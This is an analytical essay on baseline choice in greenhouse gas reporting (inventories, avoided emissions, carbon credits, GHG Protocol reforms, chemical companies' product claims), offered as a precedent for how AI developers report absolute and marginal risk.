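# Avoided-emissions claims and baseline accounting in greenhouse gas reporting as a precedent for AI risk reporting

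## Inventories, baselines and marginal risk

Greenhouse gas accounting is the practice of estimating how much carbon dioxide and other warming gases a company, project, product or country emits, and reporting the result under agreed rules. For more than twenty years, companies have published estimates of both the total tonnes they emitted in a year and the tonnes they say they kept out of the atmosphere. They calculate the total from records of fuel, electricity and purchases. To estimate the tonnes kept out, they also need a description of what would otherwise have happened, which they often write themselves.

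Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) face a similar choice when they report on the dangers of their models. They can estimate the whole probability of a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, or only what a new model adds to that probability. The second estimate requires a point of comparison, which developers mostly choose themselves. Companies, project developers and regulators have long made such choices in greenhouse gas accounting.

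### What a company emits

An emissions inventory lists the greenhouse gases that a company's operations and value chain emit in a given year, without comparing them with a hypothetical scenario. The best-known rulebook for inventories is GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, which covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and four fluorinated gases or families of gases. GHG Protocol is a standard-setting body founded by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association.

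The seven gases differ greatly in how strongly they warm the planet, so companies convert them into one unit, the tonne of CO2-equivalent. They multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential, which is its warming effect over a fixed period, usually a hundred years, relative to that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

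Companies sort their emissions into three scopes, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions*. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from the production of the goods it buys to the use of the products it sells.

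Few of these figures come from an instrument on a chimney. In most cases the company calculates them:

emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity data are quantities such as litres of diesel or kilowatt-hours of electricity, and an emission factor converts them into emissions. A firm whose trucks burn 1,000 litres of diesel multiplies by about 2.7 kg of CO2 per litre and reports 2.7 tonnes. Scope 3 inputs are much cruder. Many companies multiply their spending in a category by an industry average. Gillenwater and Broekhoff (2026) object in *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* that a company that pays its suppliers to decarbonise may then see its reported total rise because it is spending more. An inventory is therefore an estimate too, and sometimes a poor one, but every line in it refers to something that happened, so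 better records would make it more accurate.

Companies track their emissions inventories against a base year, which the US environmental regulator, EPA (2015), defines as a specific past year. A base year is easy to confuse with a baseline, which the same glossary defines as a hypothetical scenario of what emissions would have been without a project. If a firm emitted 120,000 tonnes in its base year and emits 100,000 tonnes now, its emissions have fallen by 20,000 tonnes, but comparing these two real years doesn't show why. Its electricity supplier may have closed a coal plant because of a new regulation, in which case the firm's scope 2 emissions fell without any effort on its part.

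### What a company says it avoided

GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026), a draft toward a new standard, distinguishes two kinds of accounting. Attributional accounting adds up the emissions inside a boundary over a period. Consequential accounting estimates how much a particular action changed emissions relative to a scenario without the action. That scenario is the baseline. More generally, a baseline is the reference situation from which one measures a difference in emissions or risk.

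Businesses have a fair reason to want the consequential kind. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (2025), in *Guidance on Avoided Emissions*, gives the case of a company whose low-carbon product sells well. Higher production pushes up the company's own inventory, while its customers emit less than they most likely would have without the product. A reader with only the inventory to go by would see a company getting worse. The council's remedy is to report avoided emissions as well, the estimated difference between actual emissions and those of a hypothetical, higher-emitting alternative:

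avoided emissions = baseline emissions − actual emissions

A company can measure only the actual emissions. If it sells an efficient boiler, a gas meter can record how much gas the boiler burns, but the company has to estimate how much the same house would have burned that winter without it. Data from similar houses that did not buy the boiler can improve this estimate, but the company can never check it directly. If the company makes its assessment before the sale, which the GHG Protocol calls an ex-ante assessment, it has to forecast the actual emissions as well.

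The GHG Protocol and the business council both define the baseline as the situation that would "most likely" have occurred without the action. That situation can differ between buyers of the same product. A household whose old boiler still worked would probably have kept it, so the old boiler is the baseline. A household whose boiler had just broken down would have bought a new one, so the baseline is whatever the market sells on average. A seller who does not know which case applies to its customers can argue for either baseline, and the old boiler gives the larger claim.

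Gillenwater and Broekhoff reject subtracting one kind of figure from the other, even though both use the same unit, because the two methods measure different things. GHG Protocol's existing rules already keep the figures separate.

### Carbon credits and the Clean Development Mechanism

A carbon credit turns the subtraction behind a sustainability report's avoided-emissions claim into something a company can sell. It is a tradable certificate for one tonne of CO2-equivalent that, according to the project's developer and the programme that issues the credit, the project has avoided or removed. The programme gives each credit a serial number in an electronic registry and retires it when its owner uses it. Some owners use credits to offset their own emissions, counting a tonne that somebody else avoided against a tonne they emitted.

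Programmes also adjust the calculation for leakage, the rise in emissions a project causes outside its boundary. Suppose a cement works replaces part of its coal with wood chips. Its baseline is 100,000 tonnes a year and its actual emissions are 60,000 tonnes, but the extra demand for wood causes tree felling elsewhere that releases 5,000 tonnes. The works has avoided 35,000 tonnes and receives 35,000 credits.

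Now suppose that coal was getting more expensive and the works would have cut its emissions to 80,000 tonnes anyway. The true reduction is 80,000 − 60,000 − 5,000, or 15,000 tonnes, and 20,000 of the credits represent no reduction. Issuing more credits than the emissions a project avoided is called over-crediting. The error is entirely in the baseline, so nothing at the cement works would reveal it. If buyers use the credits as offsets, they count 20,000 tonnes of their own emissions as offset by reductions that never happened.

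If the works would have made the whole switch without any credits, all the credits it receives are over-crediting. The project then belongs in its own baseline, so baseline and actual emissions are equal and the project has avoided no emissions. To exclude such projects, crediting programmes require additionality, meaning that a project would not have gone ahead without the money from carbon credits. GHG Protocol's white paper lists eight candidate wordings of the definition from various bodies, and GHG Protocol has not yet picked one. The loosest requires only that an outcome would not have occurred without the "intervention", and read literally, it admits almost any project that lowers emissions. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality criteria for credits, requires the reduction to depend on the incentive from credit revenues. An efficient boiler that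 pays for itself in saved fuel could meet the loose wording because it lowers emissions, but it fails the strict one because its owner would have bought it anyway.

The largest test of these ideas was the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. Developers of projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of emissions avoided. Governments of industrialised countries with targets under the treaty bought these credits and counted them towards their own limits, as did companies, especially those in the European Union's emissions trading system. An Executive Board under the UN climate convention approved methods for calculating baselines, registered projects and issued credits, relying on checks by accredited auditors whom the project developers hired and paid. Gillenwater and Broekhoff trace the main standards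 for project accounting, those of GHG Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization, largely to the mechanism.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Risk reporting for AI has the same pair of quantities under other names. Absolute risk is the total probability or expected size of a harm over a stated period. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with an AI model and the risk in a chosen baseline:

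marginal risk = risk with the model − baseline risk

Marginal risk uses the avoided-emissions formula with the sign reversed, since a company wants to show how much it cut emissions and an AI developer has to show how much risk it added. Judging a new system by comparison is older than frontier AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

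They describe several baselines that a developer can compare an AI model with: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The choice matters as much as it did for the boiler, as two examples with invented numbers show.

A boiler maker has an inventory of 100,000 tonnes, of which 40,000 come from the use of the boilers it sold. The customers would have emitted 70,000 tonnes with their old boilers and 45,000 with the average boiler now on the market. An AI developer estimates that the probability of a particular catastrophe in the coming year is 1.3% if it releases its new model. That figure covers every route to the catastrophe, including those that involve no AI. The probability would be 1.0% in a world with no modern AI systems (a pre-AI baseline) and 1.25% with the models already on the market but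 without the new one (a post-AI baseline).

| Comparison | Actual figure | Baseline | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers against the customers' old boilers | 40,000 t | 70,000 t | 30,000 t avoided |
| Boilers against the current market average | 40,000 t | 45,000 t | 5,000 t avoided |
| AI model against a world without modern AI | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.3 percentage points added |
| AI model against the models already on the market | 1.3% | 1.25% | 0.05 percentage points added |

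In both halves of the table, changing the baseline changes the reported difference sixfold, while the boiler maker's inventory stays at 100,000 tonnes and the probability of the catastrophe stays at 1.3%. All four subtractions are correct. Both reporters gain from a higher baseline, which raises the emissions the boiler maker can claim to have avoided and lowers the risk the developer appears to add.

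The parallel is weaker on measurement. A company can measure its total emissions more reliably than its avoided emissions. Williams and colleagues hold that for AI the difference is generally easier to measure than the total, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence from which to estimate an absolute probability. For example, a developer can give one group of volunteers access to a model and another group only a search engine, set both a task that stands in for a step towards the harm, and compare how many succeed. This does not require an estimate of the total risk. However, the experiment does not yield the 0.3 points in the table. To convert a gap in success rates into a change in the yearly probability of a catastrophe, the developer must also know how many people would try to cause one, and whether the model would lead more people to try. Without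 those figures, a developer can show that a model helps but cannot quantify either the marginal or the absolute risk.

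## The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rule of separate reporting

GHG Protocol requires the boiler maker in the example above to publish its inventory of 100,000 tonnes. The company may also publish the 30,000 tonnes it claims to have avoided, in a separate part of its report, but it may not subtract them and report emissions of 70,000 tonnes. The rule applies to most large American companies. The World Resources Institute, which hosts GHG Protocol with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), says in *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026) that GHG Protocol is used by 97% of the S&P 500 companies that report to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data.

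### What a company must report and what it may add

In the GHG Protocol's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Chapter 9 of the 2004 edition of the *Corporate Standard* says a public report shall include the company's boundaries, the reporting period, total scope 1 and scope 2 emissions, separate figures for each scope and each gas, a base year, the calculation methods, and any sources the company left out. The totals must be independent of any trade in emission allowances, offsets or credits, so a company that emits 50,000 tonnes and buys 50,000 carbon credits still reports 50,000 tonnes.

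Offsets belong under optional information, where a company should describe those it has bought or developed outside its own boundary and specify whether anyone has verified them or an external programme has approved them. It should also list reductions inside its boundary that it has sold to others, because the buyers will count those tonnes too. A company often needs no separate figure for its reductions. If it replaces a furnace and burns less gas, for example, its scope 1 emissions fall and the inventory captures the change.

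GHG Protocol addressed products in its 2011 *Corporate Value Chain Accounting and Reporting Standard*, usually called the Scope 3 Standard. Companies track their scope 3 totals against a base year, whereas GHG Protocol calls calculation against a baseline the project method. Section 9.5 covers products that lower emissions elsewhere in society, such as wind turbines compared with fossil fuel plants, or online meeting software compared with business travel. A company that estimates these avoided emissions must report them separately from all three scopes, and may not include them in its scope 3 inventory or deduct them from it. Section 11.2 lists them as optional information.

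The standard recommends, but does not require, that a company publishing avoided emissions disclose its data and methodology, the time period, and the baseline with its assumptions. It also recommends stating whether the company counted products that raised emissions as well as those that lowered them, and whether other companies might claim the same tonnes. It does not require an outside audit. A company can therefore conform by reporting its avoided emissions separately, without disclosing its baseline. Readers would then know that the figure is hypothetical, but they could not check the assumptions behind it.

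### Reasons for keeping the figures apart

A baseline is a hypothetical scenario, so choosing one "always involves uncertainty", according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard*. If the boiler maker could subtract its avoided emissions, this uncertainty would enter its main figure, which would be 70,000 tonnes with the customers' old boilers as the baseline and 95,000 tonnes with the average boiler on the market.

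The inventory also includes some estimates. For the use of sold products, the GHG Protocol has companies count the emissions they expect over the whole life of everything they sold that year, so the 2026 inventory includes the emissions expected in the 2030s from a boiler sold in 2026. Gas meter readings can eventually confirm or correct this forecast, but they can never do so for the baseline.

Several companies can also claim the same avoided tonne. If the burner maker, the boiler maker and the retailer each subtracted 30,000 tonnes, their inventories would shrink by 90,000 tonnes for a real reduction of 30,000 at most. The GHG Protocol allows a similar overlap within scope 3. When a haulier carries goods from a manufacturer to a retailer, the manufacturer and the retailer both report the truck's emissions in scope 3, because both have some influence over them. Scope 3 totals therefore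 can't be added across companies without double counting. This overlap gives both companies a reason to cut the truck's emissions, but subtracting the same reduction twice would hide emissions that are still entering the atmosphere.

Double counting matters more once someone pays for the reduction. GHG Protocol advises companies to settle by contract who owns a reduction before anyone earns credits for it, and its *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) has a chapter on credits issued within a company's operations or value chain. Suppose a dairy farm cuts its methane emissions and sells credits for the cut to an airline. Without a rule on who can count the cut, the food company that buys the farm's milk could also count it towards its own target.

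Finally, subtraction would undermine the inventory's purpose, which is comparison with the base year. Suppose the boiler maker reported 95,000 tonnes last year after subtracting avoided emissions measured against the market average. This year its factories emit 10,000 tonnes more. If it changed its baseline to the old boilers, it could report 80,000 tonnes, a fall of 15,000, even though its emissions rose.

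A change in a company's inventory does not always match the change in emissions to the atmosphere. Both standards give the example of a company whose staff fly less. Its scope 3 emissions fall because it calculates them by multiplying its flights by an average emission factor, but the aircraft may still fly with someone else in the seat. GHG Protocol accepts this inaccuracy as long as the activities companies record reduce global emissions in aggregate, and refers anyone who needs more precision to the project method. To measure how flying less affected global emissions, the company would need a baseline, which the inventory was meant to do without.

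### Two figures for the same electricity

Scope 2 reporting is a test case for requiring companies to publish two figures side by side. The GHG Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance requires "dual reporting" from any company that operates in an electricity market where buyers can get product- or supplier-specific data through contracts. The company calculates emissions from the electricity it buys with both the location-based method, which uses the local grid's average emission factor, and the market-based method, which uses the emission factor of the electricity it has contracted for. The contract need not change which power stations serve the company, since it can be a certificate that a wind farm sells separately from its power.

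In an early example from the *Corporate Standard*, the aluminium producer Alcoa began buying certificates in October 2003 to cover all the electricity used at four of its offices in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and New York. GHG Protocol presented the offices as "operating on electricity" from landfill gas and avoiding more than 6,300 tonnes of CO2 a year. Whether that reduction was real depends on whether the landfill gas plants would have run without Alcoa's money.

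The location-based and market-based methods can give different results for the same electricity use, as an example with invented numbers shows. A grid supplies 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, 20,000 from wind and 80,000 from gas plants that emit 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The plants emit 40,000 tonnes in total, so the grid average is 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A firm that uses 10,000 megawatt-hours has location-based emissions of 4,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 10,000 megawatt-hours of the wind power, its market-based emissions are zero.

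The gas plants still emit 40,000 tonnes. To keep the accounts complete, the other customers have to spread those tonnes over the remaining 90,000 megawatt-hours, which gives a residual emission factor of about 0.44 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If they keep using 0.4, they report 36,000 tonnes in total, and the other 4,000 tonnes are missing from every market-based inventory. Even with the right factor, the certificates have only moved emissions between companies' reports.

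This is the core of the objection in the GHG Management Institute's *Market-based approaches in multi-statement GHG reporting* (2025). The institute would allow a market-based method only if including it in the accounting rules makes global emissions lower than they would otherwise be. Without that effect, it argues, companies are "just shuffling the allocation of reported emissions", and the method will eventually be exposed as greenwashing. In the example, the firm's certificates lower emissions only if the income from them leads someone to build wind turbines that would not otherwise exist. A company can calculate its market-based figure without a baseline, but it needs one to show that the figure reflects any benefit to the climate.

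With 4,000 tonnes reported beside zero, a careful reader can tell that the firm reached zero through a contract and not by using less power. But dual reporting does not settle which figure counts. A firm can set its target on the market-based figure and meet it by buying certificates while its location-based emissions stay the same.

GHG Protocol (2026) reported in July that its consultation on revising the scope 2 rules had received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and that respondents differed on how to count renewable energy purchases. It is now exploring whether to offer several reporting approaches, each based on a different view of how buying electricity affects emissions. Ani Dasgupta, president of the World Resources Institute, conceded in October that the revision reflects questions about whether parts of the existing approach have consistently worked as intended.

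### The proposal for separate statements

Since 2004, the GHG Protocol has acknowledged companies' complaint that their inventories leave out reductions they cause elsewhere. The *Corporate Standard* describes a company that burns waste-derived fuel instead of fossil fuel. The company's own emissions may stay the same or even rise, while the landfill that would have received the waste emits less. Another company builds a combined heat and power plant on its site and sells the surplus electricity. Its scope 1 emissions rise, while the reduction happens at power stations outside its inventory. Both companies may report the benefit, but only as optional information that few readers look for.

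WBCSD makes the same case for low-carbon products, whose growing sales can raise the emissions in the maker's inventory. Gillenwater and Broekhoff, who are wary of corporate claims, agree that current inventory methods often fail to reflect specific efforts to cut emissions. They propose that companies report the impact of such efforts in a separate statement, alongside an inventory of physical emissions.

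GHG Protocol has been working on a similar scheme, called Actions and Market Instruments, since 2024. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025), a working draft dated 19 December 2025, went to the Independent Standards Board, which approves GHG Protocol's standards. It included an annex on what each statement might contain. A revised white paper followed in March 2026 and describes four statements. GHG Protocol invited comments on it from 31 March to 31 May.

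| Statement | What it would contain | Baseline scenario needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical GHG inventory | Emissions in scopes 1, 2 and 3, traced through physical flows of goods and energy | No |
| Market-based GHG inventory | The same scopes, with emissions allocated through contracts and certificates | No |
| GHG impact statement | Estimated effects of the company's actions on global emissions, including emissions avoided by sold products | Yes |
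| Non-GHG indicators | Measures in other units, such as money given to climate projects or the share of purchases that meets set criteria | No |

The physical inventory would remain the foundation, and the other statements would supplement it. The working group is considering separate categories in the impact statement for effects within the company, in its value chain, in its sector and beyond, with another for sold products. Companies would also have to count significant leakage. As of March, GHG Protocol had not decided whether any of the new statements would be compulsory or how far they might overlap, and it had left the quality criteria and safeguards for the next phase of work.

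On 29 July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge this work, together with its Corporate Standard, Scope 2 Guidance and Scope 3 Standard, into a single corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose rulebook for company inventories is ISO 14064-1. The announcement mentioned the two inventories and the impact statement but not the non-GHG indicators. It also reported strong public support for the approach. According to the accompanying questions and answers from GHG Protocol (2026), a public consultation on the combined standard is planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. Companies that want to start earlier should report the three components separately, "without netting between categories". The reform therefore keeps the rule against subtraction, and companies can begin to publish impact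 statements about two years before the criteria for sound statements are final.

Of the proposed statements, the impact statement gives companies the most room to overclaim, because it is the only one that requires them to describe a scenario that never happened. It would also move avoided emissions from optional information to a formal statement alongside the inventory, so readers might reasonably take the two as equally reliable. How much this matters depends on how tightly the rules define the baseline, and GHG Protocol intends to write only general rules for all sectors, leaving sector-specific detail to other guidelines.

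WBCSD has already started on that detail. In WBCSD (2024), the technical document for a consultation on its avoided-emissions guidance, the council said it aimed to prepare the guidance for at least partial integration into standard-setting. WBCSD's *Avoided Emissions in the Agriculture & Food Sector* (2026) applies the method to farming and food, and includes a step in which the company defines the reference scenario for its own product. Involving companies makes sense because the seller of a product often knows best what its customers would have bought instead, but the seller also gains from a high baseline.

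The council has put some limits on its members. Global ELR's *WBCSD publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023) explains that, under the council's original 2023 guidance, companies report avoided emissions separately and must first pass a set of "gates". The first gate requires a public climate strategy in line with current science, including targets for scopes 1, 2 and 3, so that a heavy emitter without a plan cannot point to its products instead. The gates determine whether a company may make a claim, but they don't check the size of the claim, which depends on the baseline.

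### The dispute over forest carbon

A bitter argument in 2026 concerned the physical inventory, which is supposed to need no baseline. Forests make that difficult. A timber company might fell trees holding 10,000 tonnes of CO2 in a year while the rest of its forest absorbs 12,000 tonnes. If the company may count all of that growth, its inventory shows a net removal of 2,000 tonnes. But the remaining trees would have grown anyway, so the forest holds 10,000 tonnes less than it would have without the felling, though some of that may stay stored in the sawn timber. The accounts show a net removal if the forest is compared with its own state a year earlier, and a net emission if it is compared with an unlogged forest.

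A member of the Independent Standards Board publicly resigned over the plans for forest carbon, citing governance concerns, according to Holder's BusinessGreen article *GHG Protocol accused of 'violating its own rules'*. Tim Searchinger, a Princeton researcher who was the World Resources Institute's technical director for land-related questions, also left. *Expert lämnar GHG Protocol efter strid om skogars klimatpåverkan*, in the Swedish publication Miljö & Utveckling, reports that he said developments at GHG Protocol had undermined scientific integrity in both content and process, and that he had tried to correct the problems without success. *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Accounting Today, also links a scientist's resignation from the institute to the forest carbon dispute.

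Journalists also reported on industry influence. SourceMaterial's *Lobbyists push for declaration that felling trees helps the climate* (2026), an investigation published alongside Bloomberg's, reported scientists' warnings that the timber industry's influence over the rules could derail carbon accounting worldwide. Aronoff's *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (2026) described accusations of industry capture and of secret working groups.

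These remain accusations. Searchinger was a party to the technical argument, and people who lose such arguments often blame the process. Still, the complaints came from inside both the standards board and one of GHG Protocol's two host organisations, and they concerned how GHG Protocol made decisions as well as what it decided.

The World Resources Institute replied indirectly on 21 October 2026, when a coalition of civil society groups published ten principles for governing corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. More than 40 organisations and experts backed the principles. Dasgupta welcomed them, said they broadly matched those that had guided the GHG Protocol, and agreed that no single industry should have disproportionate influence. On forest carbon, he argued for taking more time where scientific confidence or consensus is lacking,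 instead of forcing an outcome. He also defended companies' involvement, arguing that even the strongest voluntary standard achieves little if nobody uses it.

That defence reveals a weakness that exists whether or not the accusations are true. GHG Protocol cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, so timber companies can influence the forest rules even without a seat in any working group, because they can decline to use the rules. One of GHG Protocol's two hosts, WBCSD, is also an association of companies that report under the rules. However, GHG Protocol's working group on the new statements includes academics, governments and campaign groups as well as businesses, and a standard written without the businesses might rest on poor knowledge of how their products and forests are used. A government agency can make a rule binding without the consent of the companies that report under it,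 although those companies can lobby the agency while it writes the rule.

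## Avoided-emissions claims by chemical companies

Companies can publish avoided-emissions figures in their sustainability reports without anyone's approval, and they choose which products to assess, what to compare them with and how many sales to count. Chemical manufacturers have a strong interest in these figures. Their emissions inventories are large because making chemicals takes a lot of energy, but much of their output goes into other firms' products, such as insulation and car parts, where it can lower emissions that only those firms or their customers record.

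The chemical industry was early to write its own rules for avoided-emissions claims. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) and the chemical companies in WBCSD published guidelines in 2013 and revised them in 2017. ICCA (2017) backed life cycle assessment, which counts a product's emissions from production through use to disposal. In a collection of case studies, ICCA (2020) called the method an unbiased way to quantify avoided emissions and hoped all chemical companies would apply it.

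### The Stockholm Environment Institute's assessment

On 1 December 2026 the Stockholm Environment Institute, a research organisation, published *Can products avoid emissions?* (Broekhoff, 2026), which assessed the avoided-emissions claims of six large companies. BASF, Dow and DuPont make chemicals and materials, while Air Liquide, Air Products and Linde mainly sell industrial gases such as oxygen and hydrogen. The paper concluded that none of them fully complied with good-practice guardrails for responsible claims.

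That bar is demanding, because a company fails if it misses even one guardrail. Broekhoff's more damaging conclusion is that most of the claims are "purely notional", because the companies did not connect them to any deliberate action to cut emissions.

In a hypothetical example, a firm has made insulating foam for thirty years. This year it sells enough for 10,000 new houses, each of which emits 2 tonnes a year less than it would without insulation, and the firm reports 20,000 tonnes avoided. The 2-tonne figure may be accurate, but building regulations required the insulation, and a rival would have supplied the foam if this firm had not. If the firm sells enough foam for 12,000 houses next year, its claim rises to 24,000 tonnes, even if it took the extra customers from a rival with the same product. The claim would be stronger if the firm had developed a foam for old walls that builders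 could not previously insulate.

*SEI varnar för överdriven klimatnytta*, in the Swedish publication Miljö & Utveckling, describes the criticism in more detail. Some comparisons can exaggerate the climate benefit because the companies measure their products against high-emitting alternatives when low-emitting ones are available. Without a company's product, customers might also have bought a similar one from a competitor. None of the six companies describes how much of a value chain's total benefit is attributable to its own product.

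Houses would emit far more if nobody made foam, as a foam maker could point out, but comparing the world with one that has no foam makers doesn't show what a single company achieved. The industry has made claims on that scale. *EU industries masterplan to use avoided emissions as justification for inaction* (2019), by the environmental group Bellona, criticised the trade association Cefic for claiming that chemical products could avoid 2.5 gigatonnes of CO2. Bellona objected that the claim required no change to the industry's own energy-intensive production.

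Broekhoff is a party to this debate, since he and Gillenwater proposed the separate statement for the effects of companies' climate efforts earlier in 2026. His objection to notional claims follows from the same view that a company should get credit for what it changed. Comparing a company's product with an alternative shows whether the product is better than something else, not what the company changed. The comparison can help a customer choose between two foams, but it becomes a problem when the company multiplies the difference by its sales and presents the result as its own contribution to the climate. Broekhoff warns that such figures can mislead readers about a company's real environmental impact and expose its shareholders to reputational risk.

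### Common errors in product comparisons

Many companies besides these six make avoided-emissions claims. *Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products* (Russell and Akopian, 2019) reports that 36% of companies responding to a 2017 CDP survey claimed to sell products that helped customers avoid emissions. It also describes a World Resources Institute review of claims by more than 300 companies of different sizes and sectors. All of them reported that their products avoided emissions, and none explicitly considered how its products might increase emissions.

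All the companies claimed avoided emissions, which is unsurprising because the institute was reviewing such claims. None reported an increase, which is harder to excuse, since some products replace cleaner ones and others add to consumption without replacing anything. For this reason Russell (2018), in *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products*, the working paper behind the review, prefers the neutral term "comparative impacts", which can be positive or negative, to "avoided emissions", which covers only the favourable ones.

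Russell and Akopian advise television makers to compare their newest set with the product it will most likely replace, given how customers behave. Comparing it with an old model built with outdated technology would inflate the avoided-emissions claim, just as the old boilers did for the boiler maker. AI developers have a similar choice when they pick a competitor's model to compare with their own.

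A carefully calculated avoided-emissions figure can still mislead if the baseline is unrealistic. A Japanese manufacturer calculated that its double-glazed windows avoid 217.46 kg of CO2 per square metre over 30 years compared with single glazing. Russell and Akopian cite the figure as an example of counting the whole life cycle, because the company included the extra emissions from making the second pane. But the figure also assumes that the buyer would otherwise have used single glazing for 30 years. If most buyers would have installed some other double glazing, the saving is much smaller than this precise figure suggests.

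A product avoids emissions only when somebody uses it in place of a higher-emitting one, so multiplying the saving per product by total sales can overstate the emissions avoided. Russell and Akopian's example is a tablet that emits less over its life than a desktop computer. With invented figures, suppose a tablet emits 0.1 tonnes over its life and a desktop 0.5, and a company sells 100,000 tablets. Multiplying the difference by sales gives 40,000 tonnes avoided. But if only 20,000 buyers go without a desktop and the other 80,000 use both, the 20,000 replacements avoid 8,000 tonnes, the 80,000 extra tablets add 8,000, and the net effect is zero.

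A related mistake is to count a whole market that the product might win. Braskem, a Brazilian petrochemical company, developed a plastic container for chocolate drink powder and calculated that replacing every tinplate container in Brazil's 2010 market could cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes. Russell and Akopian point out that this potential reduction could shrink in practice. If plastic containers are cheaper and the maker passes on the saving, people may buy more chocolate powder, which would cancel some or all of the benefit.

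Only consequential accounting captures such effects, and the World Resources Institute recommends it for all public claims that may involve them. The institute accepts simpler product comparisons as an interim measure for some uses, because companies often lack the data for anything better.

The American telecoms company AT&T set a goal of saving, by 2025, ten times the carbon that its operations generated. Russell and Akopian do not accuse it of cheating, but they argue that it could track this goal credibly only by assessing everything it sells. Its projects to save energy in buildings and on farms may avoid emissions, but a phone plan that encourages customers to replace their handsets every two years can increase them. Leaving out the phone plan would raise the reported savings. If "operations" covered only the company's own sites and vehicles, the emissions from making the extra handsets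 would also be missing from the figure that the savings are compared with.

Several companies can claim the same avoided emissions. ISS, which advises investors, gives the example of a solar project that avoids 100 tonnes of emissions. The utility, the inverter manufacturer and the module supplier each report the full 100, so an investor who owns shares in all three could appear to have helped avoid 300. ISS says many companies report a product's entire effect this way instead of a proportional share.

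Each supplier can truthfully say that the 100 tonnes depended on its part, because the project would have failed without modules or without an inverter. None of the three has made an arithmetic mistake, but their claims can't be added together. Chemical companies constantly face this problem because they are several steps away from the final product. Bellona gives the example of electric cars, which take more chemicals to build than petrol cars. It asks what reason the transport sector would have to change if chemical makers took all the credit for the lower emissions.

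### The case for product claims

WBCSD argues that companies should publish avoided-emissions figures because a low-carbon product can make its manufacturer's inventory look worse. Its *Guidance on Avoided Emissions*, revised in July 2025, gives the example of a feed supplement that makes cattle emit less methane. If investors looked only at inventories, they might avoid the manufacturer, and its managers could improve their record by making less of a useful product. Investment Magazine's *Avoiding contortions over avoided emissions* (2024) describes the same tension for pension funds and other asset owners. They can either push the companies they own to decarbonise or invest in companies that sell climate solutions, and inventories are little help with the second strategy.

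The council admits, in remarks quoted by Investment Magazine, that some companies have used avoided emissions to draw attention away from their inventories, and that others have even subtracted them to make "abusive" claims of net zero or carbon neutrality. It tries to keep the useful part of the idea in *Guidance on Avoided Emissions*, which rules out subtraction and requires the company and the product to pass three gates before the company calculates a claim.

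The first gate concerns the company's climate strategy. The company must have published a recent emissions inventory, verified by a third party, and set near-term targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The exceptions are generous. A start-up needs only the inventory, and a company whose targets nobody has reviewed yet may qualify if it has publicly committed to align them with climate science.

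At the second gate, the company has to show, using recognised sources such as the reports of the UN's climate science panel or the European Union's list of sustainable activities, that the type of product has the potential to cut emissions. The council excludes products applied directly to fossil fuel production. A company that connects an oil field to the electricity grid, for instance, may not claim avoided emissions, even if the field then burns less oil.

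Chemical companies have more room to claim avoided emissions than oil companies. The council does not automatically exclude "fossil-derived efficiency solutions", and its examples include plastic film that preserves food, lubricants for electric vehicles and light plastic composites that replace metal in transport. The seller must provide evidence that no comparable alternative without fossil inputs is available at scale in the relevant market, monitor how customers use the product, and show that it is working to avoid locking in fossil fuels. These conditions are sensible, but the company itself gathers the evidence that no alternative exists.

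The third gate requires the reduction to be significant and to result from the product. For an ingredient or component, the company must show that the final product could not achieve a significant reduction without it. The guidance is voluntary, and the council acknowledges that it is not yet a standard.

### How much the council's rules would prevent

The rules would be most effective against outdated comparisons. The baseline, which the council calls the reference scenario, must be the most likely alternative, and when the data are uncertain, the company should choose the assumption that gives the smaller claim. A television maker that followed these rules could not use the old model as its baseline.

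But if most customers in a market still buy a high-emitting product, that product can be the correct "most likely" baseline under the council's rules, even when low-emitting alternatives are on sale. Some of the comparisons Broekhoff criticises could therefore be within the rules.

Companies can also choose how broad a comparison to make. The council shows three ways to assess a new electric car battery. The maker may compare it with the average battery, compare a car containing it with the average passenger car, or compare a ride-hailing service that uses such cars with the average service. Suppose a car with the new battery emits 24 tonnes over its life, the same car with an average battery emits 25 tonnes, and the average car on the market emits 40 tonnes. The battery maker could then claim to avoid 1 tonne per car by comparing batteries, or 16 tonnes by comparing cars.

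The council allows the wider comparison because a heavier battery that emits less in production can make the car use more electricity, so comparing the batteries alone may favour the wrong one. It also warns that a wider boundary brings more assumptions, more double counting and a smaller role for each contributor. Its model claim, for a carbon-fibre sleeve in an electric motor, uses the same kind of car fitted with an aluminium sleeve as the baseline. The guidance does not require a battery maker to choose such a modest comparison.

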